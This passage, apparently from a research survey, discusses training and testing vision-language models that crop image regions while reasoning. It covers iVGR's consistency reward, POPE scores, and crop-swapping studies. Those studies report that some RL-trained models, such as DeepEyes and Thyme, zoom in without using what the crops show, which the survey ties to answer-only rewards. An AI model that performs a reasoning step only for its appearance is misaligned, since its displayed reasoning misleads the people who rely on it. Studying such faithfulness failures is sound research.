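iVGR's training method tries to keep the benefit of boxes without requiring the model to write them. For each question, the model produces one group of responses with boxes and another in plain text. The first group earns rewards for format, answer and box overlap. The method saves the best-located response that has a right answer and an overlap score above 0.3. A judge then compares the plain-text reasoning with this saved reference and gives a consistency reward:

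- 1 if the descriptions of the image match fully
- 0.7 if the text omits details or adds new ones
- 0.3 if it does both
- 0 if it contradicts the reference

This consistency check compares two lines of reasoning, unlike those in ACRE and GRPO-CARE. The judge receives no image and treats the reference as correct. By the end of training, about half of the plain-text responses with right answers fully matched their references.

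After a supervised stage, reinforcement learning used 37,000 questions with annotated boxes and 14,000 without. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 64.2% across five tests before training, and reinforcement learning in plain text raised this to 69.1%. Training only with boxes and then testing in plain text gave 71.1%, which suggests that practice at locating objects improves reasoning without boxes. The full method reached 72.4%. Even references with an overlap below 0.1 gave 71.5%, compared with 71.0% for training on both groups without the consistency reward. Part of the benefit may therefore come from imitating descriptions that led to right answers, whether or not their boxes were accurate.

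Crops can still help when added to the full image. The team had the trained 7B model write boxes, then gave it the matching crops and asked it to reason in plain text. Its average on three high-resolution tests rose from 80.1% to 82.7%.

*iVGR* reports POPE scores as a separate check on hallucination:

| Model | Original | After the supervised stage | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.3 | 84.4 | 88.9 |
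| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.1 | 82.7 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.4 | 85.8 | 88.8 |

The supervised stage lowered all three scores, and reinforcement learning more than made up the loss in the two smaller models. The 32B model ended slightly below its starting score. The original Qwen2.5-VL models scored nearly the same at all three sizes, with 86.3 at 7B, 86.5 at 32B and 86.3 at 72B. The changes from training are small compared with differences in testing. The original 7B model scores 86.3 here but 83.6 in the Ground-R1 comparison.

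### Replacing the crops

If a model relies on the region it selects, replacing that region should change some of its answers. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this on DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*. They swapped each crop for another part of the image, usually one whose IoU with the original was below 0.1, and left the written reasoning unchanged. Accuracy on V\* barely changed. Across several tests, inserting small errors into the written reasoning hurt performance much more. They attribute this to rewards that encourage a model to zoom in without checking whether the crop is useful.

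This design probably understates how much the crops matter. Any reasoning written after the original crop stays in place, so if a step already describes a cap as black, the model can repeat that regardless of what the new crop shows. The model also still has the full image, so it can ignore a crop and still use the picture.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided the first problem by swapping in crops of the wrong region while the model was still reasoning, so that it wrote its later steps after the swap. They also ran each model without the zoom tool. The table shows the V\* results in percent.

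| Model | No crops | Own crops | Random crops | Reached the crop limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyes and Thyme did about as well with random crops as with their own, both on this test and on four others. Pixel Reasoner lost little on most tests but lost 15.1 points on one.

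The large drops in accuracy for the last three models show that these models respond to what a crop contains, but the drops overstate how much the crops help. Mini-o3 scored 82.3% with no crops, so losing useful evidence cannot by itself explain a score of 23.6%. These models often detected that a crop didn't match their request and issued new requests until they reached the limit. Requiring an answer at that point partly restored accuracy, but it stayed well below normal.

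In a finer test, Wang, Peng and colleagues replaced one crop at a time with a random one. They measured how far the probability of the right option exceeded that of the most probable wrong option, before and after each crop. In DeepEyes, this margin rose by an average of 0.41 with the real crop and 0.36 with a random one, so most of its gain in confidence did not depend on what the crop showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the margin rose by an average of 0.20 with the real crop and not at all with a random one. Its average gain is low because the margin was already above 0.95 before 64% of its crops. For the rest, the real crop raised the margin by 0.55 more than a random one did.

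Reinforcement learning with answer-only rewards appears to teach models to ignore their crops. GRPO alone can't be the cause, because Mini-o3 was also trained with GRPO and reacted strongly to wrong crops.

Two methods reward the crops themselves. *CodeV* (2025) trains a model that writes code to edit images, rewarding relevant crops and penalising large, uninformative ones. Liu, Pan and colleagues give one reward when a separate model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and another for keeping the crops small. They report substantially more faithful visual reasoning, but one of their measures of faithfulness is the same test they use for the first reward. A crop can also pass that test even if the trained model got its answer from the full image.
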